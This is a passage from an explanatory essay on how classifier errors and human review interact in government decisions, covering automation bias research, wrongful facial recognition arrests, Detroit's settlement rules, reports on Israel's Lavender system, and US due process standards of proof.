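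Talking Points Memo's *Judge Forces DOJ Lawyer to Admit That ‘Noncitizen’ Lists Have ‘High Error’* reports that Kenneth Kao, a US Justice Department lawyer, conceded in court in 2026 that it was a "fair statement" to say lists of suspected noncitizen voters had a high error rate. Officials usually compile such lists by matching voter rolls against other government records, which can be out of date for people who have since become citizens. If very few registered voters are noncitizens, even a low false positive rate can produce a list of mostly citizens, as in the gang screening.

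Kao's concession does not show that anyone lost a registration or faced prosecution because of the lists. The harm depends on what officials do with a name. If they check it against newer citizenship records first, a wrongly listed citizen may never notice. If they write to everyone on the list and cancel the registration of anyone who doesn't reply, they penalize people for not replying, as MiDAS did. Officials can restore a registration later, but a citizen who discovers the cancellation on election day may be unable to vote in that election, unless the state allows same-day registration or counts a provisional ballot.

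## What human review catches and what it misses

The usual safeguard against a classifier's mistakes is to have a person check each flag before anyone acts on it. Canada requires this for high-impact federal decisions, European law imposes similar duties, and the form used for the 2025 removals to El Salvador required a supervisor's signature. The reviewer is in effect a second classifier, who can wrongly uphold a flag or wrongly clear one. How much protection review gives depends on how often the reviewer errs and whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first classifier.

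### Review as a second test

In the gang screening described earlier, the classifier flags 5,900 of 100,000 people, of whom 950 are gang members and 4,950 are not. Suppose a reviewer clears 60 percent of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 10 percent of the right ones. The review spares 2,970 nonmembers but leaves 1,980 flagged, along with 855 members. Precision rises from 16 to 30 percent, so about 70 percent of the people still flagged are not members.

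A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, raises precision to 49 percent. If a wrongful punishment is still counted as ten times as bad as a missed member, precision must pass 91 percent, which takes five such reviews.

| Reviews | Members still flagged | Others still flagged | Precision, unrelated mistakes | Precision, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
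| 0 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 855 | 1,980 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 770 | 792 | 49% | 33% |
| 3 | 693 | 317 | 69% | 32% |
| 4 | 623 | 127 | 83% | 30% |
| 5 | 561 | 51 | 92% | 27% |

Each review adds only weak evidence that a flag is correct. Reviewers uphold 90 percent of correct flags and 40 percent of wrong ones, so each review that upholds a flag multiplies the odds that it is correct by 2.25. The original flag left those odds too low by a factor of about 52. Four such reviews multiply them by about 26 and five by about 58, so five are needed.

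The five reviews take about 12,000 separate decisions and wrongly clear 389 of the 950 members. On the same ten-to-one scale, the total harm is 946 units, only 54 fewer than the 1,000 for punishing nobody. A single reviewer could reach the threshold by clearing 98.3 percent of the wrong flags while still upholding 90 percent of the right ones. Hardly anyone could do that by reading a file, but someone who gathers new evidence might.

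### When every reviewer reads the same file

The last column of the table shows what happens when reviewers make the same mistake. Suppose 1,485 of the wrong flags rest on a false statement that no reader could detect, such as a police report that names the wrong man. Each reviewer catches six in seven of the other wrong flags, so the first reviewer still clears 60 percent of all wrong flags. A second reviewer now raises precision only to 33 percent.

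After that, more reviews lower precision, because the reviewers have already caught nearly all the mistakes they can but still clear members by accident. After five reviews, precision is lower than after one. If the reviewers all cleared the same members, precision would instead level off at about 37 percent. Either way, an official who sees five signatures on a file may think the case is close to certain when it is more likely wrong than right.

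### How people use a machine's advice

Reviewers can also adopt the classifier's mistakes, because they usually see its answer before forming their own. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make a person doubt it.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system; 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

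Other experiments find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, they switched sides of a 25 percent cut-off to match the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

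*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, and the other at 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is a different failing from automation bias, and its effect depends on the advice. When the advice is to punish, a reviewer who distrusts it will clear more innocent people but also more guilty ones.

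The choice of participants may explain some of this spread. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work like their own. The few studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since it also tested experts on their own work.

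Whether reviewers correct an error also depends on how much work it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In most agencies, clearing someone takes more work than upholding a flag.

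People find comparing faces hard even without a machine. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* puts the usual error rate at 10 to 20 percent under ideal conditions, including among professionals. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that overruling a wrong label is harder than judging the same faces with no label. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, software improved people's accuracy, most of all when they were rushed. But they never did as well as the software alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors. They did this even though the experimenters had told them its true accuracy.

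Even diligent reviewers can miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI agent that was writing code with a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. An agency will therefore learn little about its reviewers' accuracy by asking how confident they are.

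### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely. Green argues that nearly all the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones. London police, for example, judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release people.

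It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors. Explanations of how the algorithm works don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's second charge is that oversight rules legitimise bad tools. A legislature that would never let a flawed algorithm decide alone may allow it if a person must approve the result. In the gang screening example, one review cuts wrongful punishments by 60 percent, but the 1,980 that remain, plus 145 missed members, add up to 19,945 units of harm, about 20 times as much as with no programme. If the authority started the programme because review was promised, the review has done harm overall.

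One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed the use of a risk score on the ground that it had not changed the sentence. But there is no reason to show a judge a score unless it may change the sentence, and in that case the judge's discretion does not correct the score's errors.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who act on its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology had not failed. Green responds that the chief and the vendors chose to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

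Some later evidence is more favorable to reviewers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that recent work in real institutions suggests people with genuine discretion can correct errors, though it also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that judges in the cash bail trial described earlier did better than a large language model of the time, as well as better than the risk score alone. By contrast, people in a laboratory study reviewed in *Man and machine* did better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still significantly worse than the algorithm.

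Another reply is that oversight fails when nobody designs it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm the overseers cause, and calls for ways to measure this. Green would probably not object, since he accepts that better design could help and mentions experiments in which people did better when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the algorithm's.

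Green's first criticism is too sweeping, since some reviewers do catch errors. His second is stronger because it applies even to a fairly good reviewer. He proposes that an agency publish a written justification for the algorithm, with evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before using it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is appropriate when the penalty is irreversible.

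### How a match contaminates a witness

In facial recognition arrests, the second test can depend on the first. Detectives usually treat a match from the software, a machine-learning classifier, as a lead and then look for confirmation. They often show a witness a lineup of photographs of the suspect and several "fillers", who are not suspects. If the witness picks the suspect, the police seem to have two independent pieces of evidence.

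When face recognition software finds a suspect, a witness picking him from a lineup adds little evidence, because the software chose him for looking like the culprit. If witnesses pick the real culprit 60 percent of the time, and an innocent suspect whom detectives found another way 10 percent of the time, a pick has a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the innocent suspect is the closest face among 250,000 mugshots, witnesses might pick him 50 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. If only 4 percent of leads are right, as the Detroit chief's figure implies, the later evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of 240 to reach the 91 percent threshold, and the lineup contributes a factor of only 1.2.

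Before Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, they told the witness that facial recognition had returned a suspect and that they needed her to make an identification, according to *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera* (Kovera, 2024). The fillers in the photo lineup looked less like the culprit than Williams did, and the lead detective, who knew which photograph was his, was in the room.

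The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes a trained examiner who had already compared the faces, explaining why she picked Williams out of hundreds of candidates: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". The software's match, the examiner's choice and the witness's identification all agreed, but all three were based on the same resemblance.

In St. Louis, both the software and the police contaminated a witness's identification. Detectives showed a lineup to Michael Feldman, a security guard who remembered little of being attacked because of the brain injury it caused. Body-camera footage shows him putting Christopher Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointing to another man. A detective then urged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while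 on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case.

The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States, at least seven after a tainted lineup. Neither figure can be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many wrongful arrests never become public.

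One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on a mailing list for investigators had run the culprit's picture through facial recognition. A bank investigator told one county's police that the software had identified her, but told two other counties only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first case. By the third county, the result of a single unverified search looked like a conclusion shared by several investigators. Social media posts tagged in Oklahoma could have cleared her, but no detective checked where she had been.

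In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective in the town of Florence, who had arrested him for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case has not gone to trial. The Washington Post had earlier found four arrests in Florence that police made without corroborating the match. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

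### What Detroit changed

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The rules appear in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They include the following:

- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on a match and a lineup alone. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
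- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match links the suspect to the crime.
- Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the pictures one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the match.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the match, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows.
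- Examiners must disclose poor image quality, any editing and how many other photographs of the suspect the database holds.

The first two rules matter most because they require evidence that doesn't depend on the resemblance. The extra examiner is a weaker safeguard because that person looks at the same two pictures. Counting the other photographs also helps, because if the database holds five more pictures of the same man and the search returned only one, there is reason to doubt the match.

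The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. The police must notify the prosecutor of any case in which they had no independent evidence. That could help people whose cases never attracted attention.

ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit to a rigged lineup. Yu and Wessler list three such arrests by the city's police, all before the settlement. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the settlement's rules work, because wrongful arrests can take years to come to light. St. Louis had a similar policy against relying on a match, but its detectives ignored it. Detroit's rules are more likely to be followed because a court can enforce them and the prosecutor receives the search report in every case that leads to charges.

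### Twenty seconds for a decision to kill

A person whom an army kills by mistake cannot appeal, so any review has to happen before the killing. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for killing. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people.

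According to one source in a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), officers often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure the person was male, before authorising a bombing. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. This probably refers to precision, the share of people on the list who were militants, because a 10 percent false positive rate among Gaza's roughly two million people would have put some 200,000 on the list. At 90 percent precision, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. Checking a target's sex would remove any women but could not distinguish militants from other men. Under the threshold formula, killing everyone on such a list would be justified only if killing the wrong person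 were at most nine times as bad as sparing a militant. This calculation excludes anyone else the bomb kills.

The army denies this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the army called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the army also said its analysts must independently verify that a target is lawful.

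The army described its orders, while the sources described what they said officers did, so the orders may exist and officers may still have skipped the examinations. The same is true of American police departments and their policies on face matches. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the checks were as brief as the sources said, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and how many they refused, could show which account is more accurate.

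### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Huq argued against the usual reasons for giving everyone a right to have a person decide. He thinks accuracy does not justify the right, because machines often make fewer errors of both kinds than people on tasks that suit them. A wish to take part in the decision does not justify it either, he argues, since even criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers. He also rejects the complaint that machines judge people by statistics about groups, because human officials do that too.

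Huq also gave little weight to concerns about automation bias because he saw no strong evidence of it in machine learning at the time. The mammogram results have since weakened that point. He also suggested that frequent audits are a more dependable check than leaving each affected person to demand human review, and this has held up better. Many of the people MiDAS accused never learned of the accusation, so they could not have asked for a review.

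Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. Besides being statistically calibrated, the tool must not rest on flawed data, and it must meet common industry standards and satisfy due process, privacy and equality. He would not let machines make moral judgements or decide questions where no good data exist. The first exception covers much of punishment, since deciding what someone deserves is a moral judgement.

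He also concedes that human involvement can slow the state down. He writes that if keeping a person in the decision meant fewer drone strikes without seriously harming a war effort, one could plausibly speak of an obligation to do so. The reviewer wouldn't need to be more accurate than the machine to provide this benefit, but the review would need to take time, and a 20-second check would cause little delay.

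### What makes review work

Like the hearings discussed earlier, a review needs evidence from outside the file. The Washington Post concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the wrongly arrested people by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up on DNA and fingerprint evidence. Agencies should therefore tell reviewers to check specific facts, such as where the person was at the time of the crime, instead of asking them whether the file looks convincing.

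If finding such evidence took four hours for each of the 5,900 flags in the gang screening, the authority would need about 13 full-time reviewers for a year. With only two, it could spend about 37 minutes on each file. An authority that cannot afford proper checks should raise its threshold so that it flags fewer people.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject a flag, and rejecting one should not be harder than upholding it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. That can prevent careless overrides, but it also makes a wrong flag easier to uphold than to reject. For an irreversible sanction, the person who upholds the flag should be the one to give written reasons. It would also help if reviewers recorded their own judgement before they saw the score.

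Finally, someone has to count how often reviewers reverse the classifier's flags. The reviewer in the gang example would clear 3,065 of 5,900 flags, or 52 percent, so a reversal rate near zero would be alarming there, though it would be normal for a classifier whose flags were nearly always right. To tell these cases apart, an agency can mix in files whose correct answer it already knows, as Dratsch and colleagues did when they planted wrong suggestions among the mammograms. If a reviewer clears 60 of 100 planted wrong flags, their true rate of catching wrong flags is probably between 50 and 70 percent.

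Detroit's police must report every week how many facial recognition searches they ran and how many produced leads, but the rules don't explicitly require them to report how many leads proved wrong. The form that follows each lead has boxes where two commanders mark an arrest or warrant request as approved or denied, so the department could easily publish how often they deny a request.

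## How much proof and procedure the law requires

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts apply this requirement to control the risk of error by setting a standard of proof, which is the degree of certainty required for a finding against someone, and by deciding how much procedure the government owes that person, such as notice or a hearing. The standard of proof works like the threshold in the formula given earlier, and procedure affects how good the evidence is when the decision-maker applies that standard.

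### Three standards of proof

The lowest of the three usual standards, a preponderance of the evidence, requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. New York once applied it to children accused of crimes. In the case that led to *In re Winship* (1970), a judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook, while conceding that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The boy could have spent six years in a state institution. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt both to convict an adult of a crime and to find that a child did something that would be a crime for an adult.

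Justice Harlan agreed and wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. A judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, and will sometimes be wrong. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is. Harlan thought the two errors were about equally serious in a lawsuit over money, but that in a criminal trial a wrongful conviction was "far worse" than a wrongful acquittal. His reasoning follows the threshold formula, and he cited Kaplan's 1968 article on it, though he gave no numbers.

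In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too little proof, because a wrongful commitment could hurt him much more than a wrongful release could hurt the state. It required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than a preponderance but a less strict one than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

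Two of the Court's reasons fit the formula. Doctors, relatives and friends would keep observing the patient and could get a mistake corrected, which reduces the harm of a false positive. A seriously ill person who goes untreated also suffers, which increases the harm of a false negative. The Court's third reason, that psychiatrists might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, does not fit, because weak evidence doesn't make a wrongful commitment less harmful. An agency could use the same argument to defend a low threshold for an inaccurate classifier. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the reliability of psychiatry to experts and legislators.

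The U.S. Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) made permanence an explicit part of the test. New York had ended the Santoskys' rights to three of their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court, by five votes to four, required clear and convincing evidence. It said the certainty required depends partly on "the permanency of the threatened loss", and that few government actions are "both so severe and so irreversible". A mistake in the parents' favour would do less damage, since the children would probably stay in foster care and the state could bring another case, as New York had done after losing its first case against the Santoskys.

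The dissenters wanted to judge New York's procedures as a whole, including its efforts to reunite families. The majority replied that lawyers and hearings put information before a judge, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be. Similarly, a rule that an official must review every flag is incomplete unless it also states how certain the official must be before upholding one.

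The intermediate standard also applies to deportation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodby v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1966), the government asked for a preponderance of the evidence and the immigrants asked for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence" because deportation can force people to abandon every tie they have formed and go to a country where they may no longer know anybody. One of the two immigrants, Sherman, had arrived from Poland at 14, and the government's case that he had later re-entered illegally relied on a witness trying to remember events from 27 years earlier. Justices Clark and Harlan dissented because they thought Congress had already chosen a lower standard. Congress has since written a clear and convincing evidence standard into the deportation statute.

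The standard of proof does not consistently rise with the permanence of the sanction. In *Santosky*, the Supreme Court called deportation at least partly reversible, yet deportation requires the same standard of proof as permanently ending a parent's rights. A week in jail for a petty crime requires a higher standard than either. Legislatures can demand more than the constitutional minimum, and Congress requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a state ends the rights of Native American parents. Where legislatures have not raised the standard, an irreversible sanction may require less proof than a mild one simply because the law does not class it as criminal punishment.

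### The numbers judges give

Judges seldom put figures on these standards in court, but researchers have surveyed them for estimates. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reports answers from 153 to 175 federal judges, depending on the standard. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state courts. If a judge's threshold is *p*, the formula implies a cost ratio of *p* / (1 − *p*).

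| Standard | Federal judges, 1981 | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (to stop someone briefly) | 30% | 42% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Probable cause (to arrest someone) | 45% | 50% | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% | 9.1 to 9.3 |

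The average for criminal convictions is very close to Blackstone's ten to one. For deportation or the loss of a child, the implied ratio is about three to one. That seems too low when deportation leads to imprisonment or death. Applying the earlier ratio of 50 to one in those cases would require 98 percent certainty.

Judges also disagree more than the averages suggest, and small differences near certainty imply large differences in the cost ratio. McCauliff reprints a poll of ten federal judges in the same New York district. Nine put reasonable doubt at between 76 and 95 percent, which implies cost ratios from about 3 to 19. Eight put the wording used in deportation cases at between 65 and 90 percent. One of them set the deportation standard higher than reasonable doubt, at 90 percent compared with 85. In McCauliff's own survey, 21 of 171 judges put reasonable doubt at 100 percent, which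 real evidence could never satisfy.

These answers show what judges think the words mean, but judges may convict on more or less proof than they say. The later survey sampled judges who happened to be attending training conferences. Several judges told McCauliff that percentages were misleading or unknown to the law.

Jurors may distinguish less sharply than judges between standards of proof. In older surveys described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, judges put reasonable doubt at 89 percent and a preponderance at 61 percent. Jurors put them at 79 and 73, so the stricter standard would have given a defendant little extra protection. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* found that numerical definitions of the three standards changed verdicts as intended, but verbal definitions did not. A classifier with calibrated scores has an advantage here because an agency can set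 a numerical threshold and check whether the results match it.

One court has treated a witness's stated certainty almost as if it were a classifier's score. In 2004 the District of Columbia's highest court overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only evidence was a witness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority noted that few, if any, of the judges in an earlier survey would have convicted at 80 percent. A dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The result seems right, but the probability of guilt depends on how often witnesses that confident are correct, as well as on the witness's confidence.

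### The cost of a hearing

To decide how much procedure the government owes, courts usually consider three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much another safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

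The Court did not turn these factors into a formula, but they amount to a comparison of expected costs. A safeguard is worth requiring if

wrongful losses prevented × average harm of each > cost of the safeguard

The cost has to include the harm of any delay, and of wrongly clearing people.

Suppose an agency plans to stop the benefits of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are actually entitled to them. Each person receives $1,000 a month. Giving each person a hearing first would cost $500 per hearing, delay the cut-offs by two months, and prevent 80 of the 100 wrongful cut-offs, without clearing anyone who is ineligible. The agency would spend $500,000 on hearings and $1.8 million on benefits for the 900 ineligible people while they wait, which it could not recover. The total is $2.3 million, or $28,750 for each wrongful cut-off prevented. The hearings are worth holding if the average harm of a wrongful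 cut-off is greater than that.

A cheaper safeguard might be justified even if a hearing is not. If a $20 phone call to each of 1,000 people during the notice period would prevent 30 wrongful cut-offs without causing any delay, each wrongful cut-off prevented would cost about $667.

The error rate makes a large difference. In *Mathews*, the two sides' figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those appealed to a hearing. The table applies these rates to the example, along with the 85 percent reversal rate for MiDAS's computer-only fraud findings.

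| Share of cut-offs that are wrong | Wrongful cut-offs prevented | Total cost | Cost per wrongful cut-off prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 26 | $2.43 million | $92,000 |
| 10% | 80 | $2.30 million | $28,750 |
| 58.6% | 469 | $1.33 million | $2,800 |
| 85% | 680 | $0.80 million | $1,200 |

Neither of the rates in *Mathews* is the true error rate. The low one includes people who never appealed, some of whom were surely entitled to benefits. The high one covers only people who thought their cases worth pursuing, and a hearing could consider new evidence. Given those two figures, the Court reasonably declined to decide the case on statistics. But an agency that wants to skip hearings could get a better figure by fully investigating a random sample of its decisions.

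### Hearings before the loss

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before it stopped anyone's welfare payments. Recipients could appear in person, bring a lawyer and question the witnesses against them. The Court reasoned that a family on welfare may have nothing else to live on while it waits for an appeal, so a successful appeal may come too late.

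George Eldridge, the claimant in *Mathews*, wanted the same protection for disability benefits. The agency had sent him a questionnaire, consulted medical reports and let him respond in writing before it stopped paying. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. The Court held that this was enough. According to Casebriefs' summary, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and most cases are decided on routine medical reports.

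The two cases differ roughly in whether back pay can repair the loss. But disabled people can be poor too, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after the cut-off a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home, and that the family had lost its furniture and was sleeping in one bed. Hearings were taking more than a year. In explaining why Eldridge could sue before finishing his appeals, the majority accepted that he had a plausible claim to harm "not recompensable through retroactive payments", but a few pages later it described his "sole interest" as receiving the income without interruption.

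### What the comparison leaves out

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* factors measure procedure only by its effect on accuracy. People may also want a hearing because it is degrading for officials to decide their future without listening to them. The Supreme Court recognized a similar concern in *Winship* when it said that the public must be able to trust criminal convictions.

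A court could include dignity in the comparison. If being heard is worth $500 to each of the 1,000 people in the example, that alone covers the cost of the hearings, though not the benefits paid during the delay. Putting a price on respect is awkward, but leaving it out treats it as worthless. Dignity still wouldn't justify a useless hearing, because few people would feel respected by an official who listened politely and then upheld every flag.

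The comparison can also undercount harm that is spread unevenly. Suppose 90 of the 100 people wrongly cut off each suffer $1,000 of harm, while the other ten lose their homes and each suffer $300,000 of harm. The average is $30,900, just enough to justify the hearings. A judge who considered only the typical recipient would count $1,000 of harm and reject the hearings. *Mathews* encourages this mistake by directing courts to consider "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency could reduce the problem by offering an early hearing to anyone who shows that a cut-off would probably lead to eviction.

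If a data mismatch wrongly costs 100,000 people $50 each, they lose $5 million in total, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $50. A court may never hear about the total unless the victims can sue as a group, which the federal court in Michigan refused to allow in the MiDAS case.

### Labels that need no hearing

The *Mathews* factors apply only when the government threatens someone's life, liberty or property, and a damaging label may not qualify. In 1972 police in Louisville, Kentucky, sent about 800 shops a flyer of "active shoplifters". The flyer included Edward Davis, who had been arrested for shoplifting but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that injury to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property. Lawyers call the resulting test "stigma plus" because the person must also show a more tangible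 loss, such as losing a government job or a legal right.

This rule leaves a serious gap for gang databases, because police can label someone a gang member without offering a hearing, and the tangible loss may come years later from an agency that never decided whether the label was true.

Courts have been more demanding when the law itself attaches a consequence to a listing. New York needed only "some credible evidence" to add someone to its register of suspected child abusers. Childcare employers had to check the register and explain in writing if they hired someone on it. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court found that these procedures created too great a risk of error, partly because about three-quarters of people who tried to clear their names succeeded. That success rate was worrying, even though the error rate for the whole register may have been lower, since people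 with good cases were probably more likely to try.

Calling a process investigative, like calling a label mere stigma, can reduce the procedure the law requires. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed the US Commission on Civil Rights to hear accusations against officials without letting the officials question their accusers, because the commission only gathered facts and could not punish anyone. An agency that relies on this reasoning should have to ensure that nobody uses its findings as a basis for punishment.

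Protection is weaker still in national security cases. The government's terrorist watchlist held about 1.2 million people in 2017, and officials could add a name on reasonable suspicion. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the airport delays and stigma described by people on the list did not amount to a loss of liberty. Another appeals court had accepted in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) that a complete ban on flying does affect liberty, but it upheld the reasonable suspicion standard and let the government withhold secret evidence. Judges in the surveys put reasonable suspicion at 30 to 42 percent. A threshold that low implies that grounding an innocent traveller is less serious than letting a dangerous one board. That ranking is easy to defend if the danger is a bombing, but the same threshold would be far too low for imprisonment.

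Immigration law gives some people more process than others. A lawfully admitted person gets a hearing and the protection of the *Woodby* standard, but not a lawyer at public expense. A person stopped at the border may get only the procedure Congress chooses to provide. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a man agents caught 25 yards inside the country. The Court's 2025 rulings on the Alien Enemies Act required notice and a chance to go to court, but did not set a standard of proof for gang membership.

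These distinctions have little to do with how much harm a mistake would cause. A refugee stopped at the border may face the same prison in their home country as one who has lived in Texas for ten years. Longer residence adds other losses, such as a job and a family life, but it doesn't make wrongful imprisonment any worse.

### Algorithms in court

Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to score teachers by their students' test results, and low scores could cost teachers their jobs. The company kept the formula secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce the scores from the information they had. Correcting one teacher's score could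 also change other teachers' scores, so the district did not promptly fix even known mistakes.

The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop using it for such decisions, and he did not order the company to reveal its formula. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached a different result in *Loomis*, where it thought checking the answers fed into a secret formula was enough protection.

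The Houston teachers lost their separate argument that the model was too inaccurate for any rational employer to use. Courts let governments use crude methods as long as the methods have some rational connection to a legitimate aim. A constitutional challenge to a classifier is therefore often more likely to succeed if it attacks the lack of a fair chance to respond rather than the error rate.

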